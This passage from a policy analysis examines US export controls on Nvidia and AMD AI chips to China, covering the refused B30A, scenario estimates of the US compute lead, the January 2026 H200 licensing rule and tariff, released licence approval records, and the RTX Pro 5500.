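| Chips going to China | Supply | China obtains (millions of B300-equivalents) | United States obtains (millions) | US lead |
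|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Either | 0.17 | 5.17 | 31 |
| 4% of US output, smuggled | Elastic | 0.44 | 5.17 | 11.7 |
| 4% of US output, smuggled | Inelastic | 0.44 | 4.96 | 11.2 |
| 26% of Nvidia's output | Elastic | 1.30 | 5.17 | 4.0 |
| 26% of Nvidia's output | Inelastic | 1.30 | 4.32 | 3.3 |
| 45% of Nvidia's output | Elastic | 2.12 | 5.17 | 2.4 |
| 45% of Nvidia's output | Inelastic | 2.12 | 3.70 | 1.7 |
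| 45% of all US output | Elastic | 3.27 | 5.17 | 1.6 |
| 45% of all US output | Inelastic | 3.27 | 2.84 | China leads by 1.1 |

Percentages refer to the output planned before any approval. For 26% of Nvidia's output with elastic supply, China buys 0.26 × 4.34 million = 1.13 million B300-equivalents and makes another 0.17 million. The United States obtains 0.75 × 6.89 million = 5.17 million, or 4.0 times as much. (For the eighth scenario, the study's text gives China's purchases as 31% of planned output. Only 45% reproduces its result, and 31% is the resulting share of revenue.)

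The estimates range from a 31x US lead to a 1.1x Chinese lead, and depend more on how much China buys than on supply. If exports to China rise from zero to 26% of Nvidia's output, the US lead falls from 31x to 4.0x even if US buyers lose no chips. If supply is inelastic, so that exports leave fewer chips for US buyers, the lead falls only a little further, to 3.3x.

The ratios cover chips acquired during the year, not the total each country would own, which would change more slowly. Adamson and colleagues put the existing US advantage in AI supercomputers at about fivefold.

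### Testing the assumptions

The 31-fold lead is the most fragile result because its denominator, China's own output, is small and uncertain. Adamson and colleagues averaged two forecasts for Huawei, 62,000 and 160,000 B300-equivalents, and added 50% for other Chinese companies. They also estimate that China's 2026 HBM production could support only 55,000 B300-equivalents, so the rest would need stockpiled memory. Without those stockpiles, the lead would be more than 90-fold.

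Measuring in TPP, by contrast, raises the estimated US lead, because it counts Blackwell chips' 4-bit arithmetic, which Huawei's chips lack. At 16 bits, one B300 equals about three Ascend 910Cs instead of nearly five. On that measure, the lead with no exports would be about 21 if US output consisted mainly of B300s. The scenarios with large exports hardly change, since most of China's computing power would then come from Nvidia too.

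They also depend little on the estimate of US supply. If US companies made 50% more chips than expected, the lead with no exports would rise to 46. But China's purchases are calculated as a percentage of Nvidia's output, so they would grow too, and the lead with sales of 26% would rise only from 4.0 to 4.2.

Supply would probably have fallen between the two extremes. A B30A uses half as many processor dies and half as much memory as a B300, so when either is scarce, every two B30As made for China would mean one fewer B300 for other buyers. The B30A's cheaper packaging would have eased a shortage of packaging, but not of dies or memory.

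China's share of sales is a bigger uncertainty. The 26% figure is the share of revenue that Nvidia earned in China before the 2022 controls, when gaming cards were a much larger part of its business. In 2026, a 26% share would mean sales of about 2.3 million B30As, worth $51 billion at $22,500 each. A 45% share would mean 3.9 million, worth $88 billion. By comparison, Chinese companies ordered $16 billion of H20s in early 2025. The study supports the 45% figure by citing China's purchases of chipmaking equipment in 2024, when several foreign suppliers earned well over 40% of their revenue there, but the Chinese government supported those purchases.

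Adamson and colleagues expected the Chinese government's restrictions on Nvidia chips to be short-lived because domestic factories could not meet demand, but so far the restrictions have lasted. In May 2026, after the US government had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the H200, Tom's Hardware reported Trump as saying that China "chose not to" approve the purchases. Six months later Nvidia stopped shipping licensed H200s to China, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). The B30A might have done better, since it was faster and cheaper than the H200 and Chinese companies had privately called its price a good deal. But a forecast that Nvidia would sell China a quarter of its output now looks high for any chip that needs the Chinese government's approval.

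The smuggling estimate is uncertain too. The study takes an estimate of 140,000 smuggled chips in 2024 and treats them all as H100s, which gives 4% of US production. The same percentage in 2026 would be 276,000 B300-equivalents, more than China's assumed domestic output.

Smuggling has continued. Ferreira (2026), in *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*, reports asking prices of up to $3.4 million per server, five to six times the US price. If buyers paid that much for all 276,000 smuggled chips the study assumed, at eight to a server, they would spend about $117 billion. Even half that total is implausible, so either smugglers bring in fewer chips than the study assumed or most of the chips are cheaper models. Nvidia called smuggling "a drop in the bucket" in October 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside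 state-owned China Telecom's network*, though the company has an interest in saying so. The US lead in new chips for a year with a ban probably lies between the study's figures of 11 and 31.

If the B30A had been approved, Chinese buyers could have matched the performance of one B300 server by buying two B30A servers for about $590,000, roughly a sixth of the highest black-market asking price for a B300 server.

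### The argument over selling it

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued in general terms for selling to China. Tom's Hardware's *Trump says no Blackwell chips to be sold to China* quotes him as saying that Nvidia's participation in the Chinese market would be "really good for America" and "really good for China". Evertiq (2025) reports that he told the administration that Chinese dependence on US hardware benefits American technology. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, made the same argument more bluntly when he defended sales of the H20. He said the aim was to sell China enough for its developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack", meaning Nvidia's chips and the software that runs on them.

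There is good evidence of this dependence. Adamson and colleagues, who oppose the sales, write that Chinese companies train their models overwhelmingly on American chips. Supporters of the sales fear that a ban will push those companies' programmers to learn Huawei's software instead. A CNBC reporter, quoted in investingLive's *Trump told Xi* (2025), warned that delay "lets developers migrate to Huawei". Huawei could then use its Chinese revenue to improve its chips and sell them abroad.

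Adamson and colleagues reply that Huawei's problem is production. By their estimate, the United States and its partners have 35 to 38 times China's capacity to make advanced processor dies, after adjusting for quality. A much larger share of China's dies are defective, which raises the effective advantage to between 170 and 180 times. The US side would also make 70 times as much HBM in 2026. If Huawei can already sell every chip it makes, Nvidia's sales take no customers from it. They also expect the Chinese government to reserve part of the market for domestic suppliers, for example by banning American chips from critical infrastructure.

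China's treatment of the H200 supports the second half of that reply. The government protected the market for Chinese chips even when a better American product was available, so offering the B30A would probably have done little to weaken Huawei. But the same behaviour undermines the warning that China would buy enough B30As to match US computing power, because a government determined to build up Huawei would have limited those purchases too.

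The reply answers the software argument less fully. Chinese programmers who cannot get Nvidia chips have a stronger reason to fix the faults in Huawei's tools, and those improvements would last after Huawei's production problems ended. Neither side has offered a measurement of how much a ban speeds this up. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Please Do Not Sell B30A Chips to China*, doubts that selling chips would prevent it. He argues that the Chinese government would take the B30As and then move its companies to Huawei when Huawei was ready. He also argues that users abroad grow more attached to an AI model than to the chips it runs on, so the B30As would mainly help Chinese models win customers from American ones.

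If B30A sales had made up 26% of Nvidia's planned output, they would have brought in $51 billion a year, of which the US government would have received about $7.6 billion at the same 15% share as for the H20. Mowshowitz points out that Nvidia was already selling everything it could make and expected $500 billion in revenue through 2026. Unless it could increase production, chips for China would replace sales to other customers, and Nvidia and its shareholders would gain little. Mowshowitz also takes a 9% rise in Nvidia's share price as a sign that investors expected large Chinese orders, but the company had announced many partnerships and the $500 billion forecast on the same day.

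Officials also argued that the chips for China were too weak to matter. In July, Lutnick had described the H20 as only Nvidia's "fourth best" product. According to the CNBC report, the B30A would have had half the performance of the B300 and been a generation behind Rubin, Nvidia's next architecture, by the time it went on sale in mid-2026. This argument is somewhat persuasive for a company that needs the fastest possible single server, but much less so for training. Adamson and colleagues' estimate implies that a Chinese developer could match a B300 cluster for training by spending a fifth more. The extra cost of matching a Rubin cluster would have been larger, but they did not calculate it.

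Opponents of the sales worried mainly about military use and about China catching up in AI generally. Konstantin Pilz, a researcher at RAND, told Domino Theory that exporting the B30A would be a "drastic and unprecedented weakening of export controls". John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, wrote to Lutnick that American chips should not train models for China's military and censors. Domino Theory also quotes researchers who expect faster computers to speed up the design of missiles and drones. That concern applies less to the B30A than to the H100, because engineering simulations often need 64-bit arithmetic and the B30A's rumoured speed at 64 bits is 0.7 trillion operations per second, about a fiftieth of the H100's. The B30A would still have been well suited to image recognition for drones and to other military uses of neural networks.

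A refusal is also easier to reverse than an approval, because the government cannot take back chips that customers have received. Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, said "it's gone forever" about exports of any physical chip. If the government instead approves a chip a year later than it might have, the delay loses some sales and some influence over Chinese developers.

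When the White House decided against the B30A, Huang warned that China could pull ahead in AI, according to The Decoder's *U.S. blocks Nvidia’s downsized AI chip*. Adamson and colleagues acknowledge China's advantages in electricity generation and in the number of science graduates, but argue that these are a reason for the United States not to sell computing power, because it is the one important input in which the country is clearly ahead.

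On the evidence available in late 2025, the case for refusing was stronger. The B30A would have removed most of the cost disadvantage the rules had imposed on Chinese developers, and Huawei could not have made enough chips to replace it. The claim that China would reach parity was much weaker, because parity would have required tens of billions of dollars in purchases that the Chinese government might not have allowed.

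### From Trump's remark to the refusal

Trump raised the possibility of a reduced Blackwell on 11 August 2025, the day he confirmed the 15% arrangement for the H20. He ruled out selling the full chip but said he might make a deal on a weaker version: "Take 30% to 50% off of it." That cut would give the B300 a TPP of 30,000 to 42,000 and 1,250 to 1,750 trillion operations per second at 16 bits. The reported B30A was at the bottom of this range. Trump mentioned no limit on the number of chips.

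Huang confirmed on 22 August that Nvidia was offering China a successor to the H20 for AI data centres. "That's not our decision to make," he said of approving the chip (Kurtenbach 2025, *‘It’s up to, of course, the United States government’*). Lutnick had already told CNBC that Huang was probably "pitching the president all the time".

The administration's stated policy was more restrictive than Trump's remark suggested. In October, a White House AI adviser said the government planned to approve only less advanced chips such as the H20, in quantities that would preserve the US lead. In Congress, supporters of stricter controls were promoting the GAIN AI Act, a bill to give American buyers of AI chips priority over Chinese ones. Microsoft, one of Nvidia's largest customers, backed it.

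The Wall Street Journal reported that Trump had planned to raise Blackwell sales with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, when they met in South Korea on 30 October, after Huang asked for approval, but dropped the idea at the last moment. The Journal's report is cited here from *Trump blocked Nvidia from exporting its advanced Blackwell AI chips to China* (2025), an article on the cryptocurrency news site Cryptopolitan. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Says Nvidia Chip Talks With Xi Didn’t Cover Blackwell* (2025) reports that Trump told reporters afterwards that he and Xi had discussed chips but not Blackwell, which fits the Journal's account.

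Nvidia had not formally applied for licences. Huang said that week that the Chinese government had made clear "they don't want Nvidia to be there right now". On 31 October he was asked whether Nvidia would sell Blackwell chips in China and answered, "I hope so someday" (Fortune, 2025). A few days later Trump said in an interview that the United States would keep the most advanced chips for itself, which did not obviously rule out selling China a reduced version.

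On 6 November, The Information reported that the White House had told other federal agencies it would not permit sales of the B30A. Nvidia had already given samples to several Chinese customers, according to Reuters' summary in ARY News' *US to block Nvidia's sale of scaled-down AI chips to China* (2025). Business Recorder's *US to block Nvidia’s sale of scaled-down AI chips to China* (2025) adds that Nvidia was modifying the design in the hope of changing the government's mind. The company told Reuters only that it had "zero share" of China's market for data-centre computing and did not include that market in its forecasts. BIS published no rule or licence denial, so the reasons for the decision are not on record. In December, Trump approved sales of the older H200 instead.

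The B30A does not seem to have come up again by name in 2026, but Blackwell sales to China have. In November 2026, during a summit in Shenzhen, Trump told Fox News that he would allow them in two or three years, when Nvidia would have something better. *Trump says Nvidia could sell Blackwell chips to China in three years* (2026) notes that this could be after his term ends in January 2029. By 30 November he was again ruling out Blackwell for China, according to Times of Oman's *Trump praises Nvidia CEO Huang, rules out China getting Blackwell chips* (2026).

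Congress may temporarily take this decision away from the president. In July 2026, Senator Jim Banks got the AI OVERWATCH Act into the Senate's version of the annual defence bill (WBIW, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). The act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). On 3 December, the last committee chairman whose approval was needed agreed to attach it to the final bill, but Congress had not yet voted on that bill.

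## December 2025 to July 2026: the H200 rule and chips made only for China

On 8 December 2025, about a month after reports that the White House had refused the B30A, President Trump announced that Nvidia could ship the H200 to "approved customers" in China. Nvidia had sold the chip, an upgraded H100, in the United States since 2024. The US government would receive 25% of the revenue, compared with 15% for the H20. Trump offered the same terms to AMD, Intel and other US chipmakers, according to JD Supra's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*.

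The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), a press release of 13 January, announced a rule to carry out this decision. The rule took effect two days later. Nvidia still needs a licence to sell H200s in China, but BIS now reviews applications case by case if the chip and the sale meet certain conditions.

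### The limits and the conditions

A chip qualifies only if its TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 GB per second. The H200 is about 25% under both limits, at 15,832 and 4,800. AMD's competing MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, so BIS probably chose the TPP limit to include it. In a law firm's analysis, *BIS Paves the Way for Chip Exports to China*, Mortlock, Mosman and colleagues (2026) describe the rule as narrowly tailored to these two products.

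The exporter must show that sales to China will not delay any American order or take factory capacity away from similar or better chips for American customers. The total TPP of a product shipped to China and Macau also may not exceed 50% of the total TPP of that product shipped to US customers for use in the United States since sales began. All units of a product have the same TPP, so China can get at most one chip for every two that American customers have received.

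*New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, an analysis by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, estimated the cap at 900,000 H200-equivalents for Nvidia's and AMD's chips combined. It projected that the cap would rise by about 150,000 a quarter at first, then level off as American customers switched to newer chips.

Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, argued that BIS could not approve any H200 licence in good faith, because American demand for AI chips far exceeded supply. The Institute for Progress found little evidence that exporting H200s Nvidia already had in stock would conflict with American demand, since worldwide sales of Nvidia's older chips had been low. Newly made H200s, however, compete with Blackwell chips for much of the same memory, processor and packaging capacity. BIS gave no method for deciding when a sale diverts supply, and IAPS pointed out that the agency cannot see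 the chip factories' order books.

The exporter must also confirm that the chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons use, and that no company on BIS's Entity List of restricted buyers is involved in the sale or will use the chips remotely. The exporter must also describe how the customer screens its users and protects its buildings, and list any cloud customers from China and seven other places. A Chinese cloud company may not transfer models trained on the chips to users not listed in the application unless BIS agrees.

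IAPS doubted that BIS could enforce these promises. Once the chips are in China, BIS can do little except refuse the next licence, which would not deter a buyer that had already received several hundred thousand H200s. BIS might not even notice a Chinese company giving a model to an undeclared user.

Before each shipment, an independent laboratory in the United States must confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the application states. It may test a sample instead of every chip. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and no financial interest in the sale. BIS can disqualify it at any time.

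BIS reviews licence applications case by case only for chips exported from the United States to users in China or Macau. It still presumes denial for chips shipped to China directly from another country, and for chips going to Chinese companies' data centres outside China and Macau. Alibaba therefore has a better chance of getting a licence for H200s in Beijing than in Singapore.

### How the government collects its 25%

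The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the H200's processor, so Nvidia has to bring the chips into the United States for testing before sending them to China. On 14 January, Trump issued a proclamation imposing a 25% tariff on such imports (*Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products*, Federal Register, 2026). He used section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which allows tariffs on national security grounds.

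The tariff applies to two narrow ranges of specifications, according to White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*:

| TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB per second) | Chip that fits |
|---|---|---|
| 14,000 to 17,500 | 4,500 to 5,000 | H200 |
| 20,800 to 21,100 | 5,800 to 6,200 | MI325X |

CNAS (2026) found that the H200 and the MI325X were the only two chips covered by both the rule and the tariff. The H100 is under both of BIS's limits, but its memory is too slow for the tariff to apply. IAPS took the narrow ranges as a sign that BIS would approve only the H200 and the MI325X.

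The tariff avoids the most obvious legal objections to the 15% share of H20 revenue. The Constitution prohibits taxes on exports but not on imports, and JD Supra suggests that a tariff may let the government collect its share without breaking the ban on licence fees. But the proclamation exempts chips imported for American data centres, research, startups, consumer products and public agencies, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026). The tariff therefore falls mainly on chips that are about to be re-exported, and a court might treat it as a disguised export tax. IAPS thought the arrangement might not survive a legal challenge, but that Nvidia and AMD were unlikely to bring one because they benefit from the arrangement.

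IAPS estimated that the tariff could raise at most about $6.75 billion, equal to 0.13% of federal tax revenue in 2025. That implies a price of $30,000 per chip:

900,000 × $30,000 × 25% = $6.75 billion

### How the rule applies to each chip

| | TPP (must be under 21,000) | Memory bandwidth (must be under 6,500 GB per second) | Sold in the United States by January 2026 | Review policy, on a reading of the text |
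|---|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Yes | Case by case |
| H100 | 15,832 | 3,350 | Yes | Case by case |
| RTX Pro 6000 (server version) | about 8,000 | 1,597 | Yes | Case by case |
| H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | Designed for China | Probably presumption of denial |
| RTX 6000D | 2,372 | 1,398 | Designed for China | None, if it needs no licence |
| B30A (reported) | 30,000 | 4,000 | Never released | Presumption of denial |

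The B30A is within the memory bandwidth limit, but its estimated TPP is too high. Even without the 4-bit circuits that put it over the TPP limit, the cap would allow no exports of the chip, because Nvidia has never sold it in the United States.

The limits do not affect the RTX 6000D as long as the card needs no licence. If BIS sent Nvidia a letter requiring a licence, the card would have the same problem as the H20.

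The H20 easily meets both limits, but Nvidia designed it for China and has had little reason to sell it in the US. If US shipments are close to zero, the cap on shipments to China, set at half of US shipments, is also close to zero. Nvidia cannot count US sales of the H100 toward the H20's cap, even though the two chips share a die. The Bureau of Industry and Security identifies a product by its TPP, memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, memory size and peak power, and the H20 differs from the H100 on most of these.

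The one possible source of an H20 allowance is the chips Nvidia sold to a customer outside China in 2025 for about $650 million, or roughly 54,000 chips at $12,000 each. If that customer was American and used them in the United States, Nvidia could export 27,000 H20s to China, with the combined computing power of about 4,000 H100s.

BIS also wrote in the rule's summary that a chip had to be commercially available in the United States when the rule was published. The regulation does not contain this requirement and bases its cap only on how many units the exporter has shipped there. The cap still rules out a chip made only for China, because it has no US shipments. But a chip that went on sale in the United States after January 2026 would fail the summary's requirement and could still build up an allowance under the regulation.

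The law firm Morgan Lewis concluded that designs made solely for export are not eligible under the rule. Tom's Hardware similarly wrote in *U.S. posts official H200 and MI325X AI GPU export rules to China* that the conditions effectively rule out products sold only in China.

### Which policy governs the H20

It is less clear whether the rule covers the H20. BIS wrote in the summary that the rule applies to the H200, its equivalents and "less advanced chips", which seems to include the H20. But BIS amended the licensing policy for chips listed in the export rules, and the law firm Fenwick describes case-by-case review as available for chips in entry 3A090.a. The H20 has too little computing power to be in that entry. It needs a licence only because of the April 2025 letter, which BIS based on section 744.23.

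If the rule does cover the H20, BIS should presume denial, because the chip has too few US sales. If it does not, section 744.23 still sets a presumption of denial for most applications for China. In January, BIS added an exception to that section for listed chips that meet the new conditions, but this does not help the H20. An older exception might help, because it allows case-by-case review when a foreign-made product performs the same function and does not need a licence under the section. Nvidia could argue that a Huawei chip is such a product, but BIS would have to agree.

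As written, the rules most likely subject H20 licence applications to a presumption of denial. But BIS had already approved H20 licences in August 2025 under the older text, and the Congressional Research Service cited those approvals as an example of BIS using its discretion to decide case by case. BIS did not mention the H20 in the January rule and does not appear to have clarified its position since, so the prospects for another H20 licence probably depend more on what the administration wants than on the text.

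### What the H200 adds to the H20

The H200 has 6.7 times the H20's computing power, 20% more memory bandwidth and 47% more memory. The standard training run takes about 3,250 H200s, the same as the number of H100s. The decode limit for one user is about 69 tokens per second (4,800 GB per second ÷ 70 GB).

| | H20 | H200 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips for 10^25 operations in 90 days | 21,700 | 3,250 |
| Cost of those chips | about $260 million | about $98 million |
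| Minimum time for a 2,000-token prompt, 70-billion-parameter model, 16-bit arithmetic | 1.9 seconds | 0.28 seconds |
| Decode limit for one user of that model (tokens per second) | 57 | 69 |
| Conversations of 4,096 tokens that fit beside the model | 19 | 52 |
| Memory left per chip with DeepSeek's R1 on eight chips | 12 GB | 57 GB |

The costs are based on prices of $12,000 per H20 and $30,000 per H200. If Nvidia passed the whole tariff on to its customers, the H200s for the training run would cost about $122 million, still less than half as much as the H20s. They would also need far fewer servers and much less networking equipment.

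The H200 and H20 are closer in value for decode. With both chips' memory full, an H200 produces about 2.2 times as many tokens per second as an H20 but costs 2.5 times as much, so the H20 is slightly better value on chip price alone. Adamson and colleagues' estimates imply that a server with eight H200s costs about $300,000 and one with eight H20s about $156,000. At those prices, the H200 server produces 17% more tokens per dollar. Adding the tariff would raise its price to $360,000 and make the two servers about equal in tokens per dollar.

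The H200's extra memory helps most with large models. If every chip keeps its own copy of the conversation records, eight H200s can hold R1 and about 800,000 tokens of conversation, while eight H20s can hold R1 and about 170,000. The H200 also processes prompts much faster, so a service that handles long documents would benefit even if its decode costs stayed the same.

The H200 was still a useful chip for leading AI companies when Trump approved it. According to the Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented AI clusters that month mainly used Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100 and H200. The institute estimated that a Chinese company could match a B300 training cluster with H200s for about 50% more money. (Its estimate for the B30A was about 20% more.)

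Huawei's Ascend 910C had less computing power and memory bandwidth than the H200, and Huawei did not plan to match the H200 before the last quarter of 2027, according to the institute.

### Why the stronger chip is easier to license

The 2023 thresholds allowed unlimited sales of any chip below them, so Nvidia had an incentive to design chips just under the limit. The January 2026 rule allows much stronger chips but limits the number sold to China based on the number sold to Americans. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that the conditions were meant to keep China's advanced computing capabilities from exceeding "the capabilities or supply capacity of the United States". A chip that Americans do not buy adds nothing to US capacity, so the rule provides no allowance for selling it to China.

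This removes the incentive to design chips around the export limits, as Gina Raimondo had complained Nvidia was doing. Cutting down a chip for China now makes it harder to license, because the new version starts with no US sales. For example, the full RTX Pro 6000 can qualify for case-by-case review, but the slower RTX 6000D could not if it needed a licence.

The result is hard to justify for an individual sale. Under the new policy, BIS can approve 75,000 H200s for one customer, but on the most likely reading it should normally refuse the same customer 75,000 H20s, which together have the computing power of only 11,200 H100s. The rule makes more sense as a limit on China's total, if BIS enforces the cap.

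That limit is fairly loose for training. The estimated 900,000 H200s would have about 4.5 times the computing power of the 1.33 million H20s that Chinese companies ordered in early 2025. But their total memory bandwidth would be 19% lower, so the H20s would have been more useful for decode with few users per chip.

The cap still makes a large difference compared with unlimited sales. By TPP, 900,000 H200s equal about 237,000 B300s. On Adamson and colleagues' assumptions, they would have reduced the US lead in new computing power from 31 times to about 13 times if all of them had arrived in 2026 without reducing supply to American buyers. The Institute for Progress estimated that H200 exports without a cap would leave a US lead of between 1.2 and 6.7 times, depending on how many China bought and how much American companies used Blackwell's 4-bit arithmetic.

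### China's reluctance and the first months without sales

In the same week that BIS issued the rule, the Chinese government reportedly told several companies that it would approve H200 imports only in special cases, such as for universities and research institutes. The law firm Covington (2026) warned that Chinese regulators might therefore block many of the sales that BIS licensed.

Emerging Technology Observatory's *Acceleration or Autonomy?* describes a debate in Chinese official media and among Chinese policy commentators over whether to buy H200s to speed up AI development or refuse them to build up domestic suppliers. The government had faced a similar choice in September 2025, when it told large companies to stop buying the RTX 6000D, but the H200 was much harder to replace with a Chinese chip. The Institute for Progress had expected Chinese companies to buy many H200s, partly because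 the government had not restricted them. The companies were interested, but the government introduced restrictions about five weeks later.

On 24 February 2026, a Commerce Department official told Congress that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *US export control agency has lost nearly a fifth of its licensing* blamed delays at BIS, which had lost many of the staff who process applications. Those delays could plausibly explain the lack of sales in the first months, but they cannot explain why chips with approved licences had still not shipped in May.

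### The approval records

Export licence applications are normally confidential. On 19 November 2026, Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power under the Export Control Reform Act to publish BIS's records for the H200 and the MI325X. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) calls the release the most detailed disclosure in the history of the act.

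Companies had applied to sell 3,444,160 of the chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, according to J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026). By 11 May, BIS had approved 21 applications for a total of 879,868 chips, about a quarter of the number requested. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) lists the main buyers:

| Buyer | Nvidia chips approved | AMD chips approved |
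|---|---|---|
| ByteDance (including a subsidiary) | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Tencent (including a subsidiary) | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | None listed |
| DiDi, a ride-hailing company | None listed | 75,000 |
| Kuaishou, a video app company | None listed | 75,000 |
| Baidu | 43,000 | None listed |
| BYD, a carmaker | 4,000 | None listed |

These approvals total 572,000 chips, so other buyers account for about 308,000. The repeated figure of 75,000 suggests that BIS limited how many chips each customer could get from each manufacturer, although the January rule contains no such limit. In December, Nvidia had applied to send Tencent 445,000 H200s. Smaller licences partly address IAPS's concern about enforcement, because a customer that wants more chips later has a reason to keep its promises.

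An MI325X has about 1.3 times the TPP of an H200, so the approved chips together had the computing power of roughly a million H100s. That is about five times the computing power of the H20s ordered in early 2025, and enough for about 300 of the standard training runs at once. Tencent's 75,000 H200s alone could complete two training runs of 10^26 operations at once in 90 days.

The total is slightly above IAPS's January estimate of the cap, but that does not prove that BIS broke its own rule. The cap rises with US sales, and it limits exports rather than approvals, so BIS can approve chips that never ship. It also applies to each product separately. AMD would need to have shipped at least 600,000 MI325Xs to US customers to deliver the 300,000 chips listed for it above.

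About 272,000 of the approved chips, or 31%, were for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD, which the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies. McGuire called this "astonishing" and questioned whether the Commerce Department had carried out a serious security review, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). He described the chips as having been sent to China, but the records show only approvals. The January rule also uses BIS's own definitions of military users and does not exclude companies for being on the Pentagon's list. The approvals may therefore have complied with the rule, but that would not answer McGuire's objection that the review was too weak.

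The committee also wrote that Nvidia's applications named companies that might be fronts for smuggling. Nvidia said the licences came with strict conditions and limited volumes.

### Few deliveries by July

BIS's tables list the licences as "Approved, not shipped", and Reuters reported the same month that none of the roughly ten cleared companies had received any H200s. By then, the best explanation for the lack of deliveries was China's refusal to approve the purchases, which Trump cited. The US had already approved the licences, and the number of chips in the applications suggested strong interest from customers. The testing and security conditions may have caused further delay.

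On 14 July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that shipments had begun but there had been "very few", as Shepardson and Freifeld reported for Reuters. BIS was still issuing licences. A unit of the telecoms equipment maker ZTE and two other Chinese companies were among the latest to receive approval for Nvidia or AMD chips.

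## September to December 2026: the RTX Pro 5500, remote access and the halt in H200 sales

In September 2026, Nvidia released the RTX Pro 5500, a graphics card that Chinese companies can reportedly buy without a US licence. They soon ordered far more than Nvidia could make. In November, BIS extended its licence requirements to many chips in foreign data centres that Chinese companies rent, and Nvidia disclosed that it had stopped shipping H200s to China.

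### The RTX Pro 5500 beside the RTX 6000D

Nvidia added the RTX Pro 5500 to its website in mid-September, apparently without a press release, according to *NVIDIA's Beastly RTX Pro 5500 Blackwell Packs 84GB GDDR7* (Lilly, 2026). The card has the same GB202 processor and 84 GB of GDDR7 as the RTX 6000D, and its memory bandwidth of 1,398 GB per second matches the figure HPE lists for the older card.

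The RTX Pro 5500 and the RTX 6000D differ mainly in how much of the GB202 processor Nvidia left switched on. The RTX Pro 5500 has 170 of the 192 processor blocks active and the RTX 6000D has 156, according to TechRadar's *The RTX PRO 5500 runs the exact same GB202 configuration* (2026). That gives the newer card 21,760 general-purpose cores, 9% more than the RTX 6000D and the same number as the RTX 5090 gaming card.

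| | RTX Pro 5500 | RTX 6000D | RTX Pro 5000 (72 GB version) | RTX Pro 6000 (server version) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active processor blocks | 170 | 156 | 110 | 188 |
| Memory (GB) | 84 | 84 | 72 | 96 |
| Memory bandwidth (GB per second) | 1,398 | 1,398 | 1,344 | 1,597 |
| TPP | 2,400 to 4,800 if slowed for export (estimate) | 2,372 | about 4,100 | about 8,000 |
| Decode limit for one user, 70-billion-parameter model (tokens per second) | 20 | 20 | 19 | 23 |

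The width of the connection between the card's memory and its processor is uncertain. Nvidia's partner PNY lists it as 416 bits, which Lilly thought could be a typing error for 448. TechRadar reports that the card has 28 memory chips of 3 GB each, as the RTX 6000D does. If each pair of chips shares a 32-bit channel, there are 14 channels, or 448 bits in total. Nvidia therefore probably reused the RTX 6000D's memory design.

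Nvidia made the RTX 6000D only for China, but it sells the RTX Pro 5500 in both China and the United States. The reseller SHI Government Solutions listed the RTX Pro 5500 at $17,999, while Chinese companies ordering in bulk pay about $11,400.

### Why Nvidia can export it

Tom's Hardware's *China’s tech giants drop $35 billion on export-compliant Nvidia RTX Pro 5500*, which relays a Reuters report, describes the card as fully compliant with US export restrictions. The card has the same memory bandwidth as the RTX 6000D, and its only link is a PCIe 5.0 connection, according to *NVIDIA представила ускоритель RTX Pro 5500 Blackwell Workstation Edition* (2026) on the Russian trade site ServerNews. Like the RTX 6000D, it therefore stays within the bandwidth limits reported in April 2025.

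Its computing power is harder to establish, because ServerNews lists the card's main specifications without a figure for AI arithmetic. The closest guide is the RTX Pro 6000, which NVIDIA rates at 4,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second with sparsity, or 2,000 trillion without it. Scaling by the number of active blocks gives the RTX Pro 5500's TPP at full speed:

2,000 × (170 ÷ 188) × 4 ≈ 7,200

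The RTX 5090 has the same 170 blocks and a TPP of about 6,700. Either figure is well over the 4,800 threshold, so a card running at full speed could not go to China without at least advance notice to BIS. Nvidia could have avoided this by slowing the matrix units, as it did on the RTX 6000D and the RTX 5090D. The 2023 rule treats the possible designs as follows:

| Possible TPP | Performance density | If BIS considers it a data-centre product | If BIS considers it a workstation card |
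|---|---|---|---|
| 2,372, as on the RTX 6000D | 3.1 | No licence or notice | No licence or notice |
| 4,750, as on the RTX 5090D | 6.2 | Licence | No licence or notice |
| 6,700 to 7,200, at full speed | 8.8 to 9.5 | Licence | Advance notice |

Nvidia most likely slowed the card. It could have tried the advance-notice procedure for the RTX 5090, but it made a slower version for China instead. The procedure would also be risky to rely on for orders of several million cards, because BIS can object before the first shipment under any purchase order.

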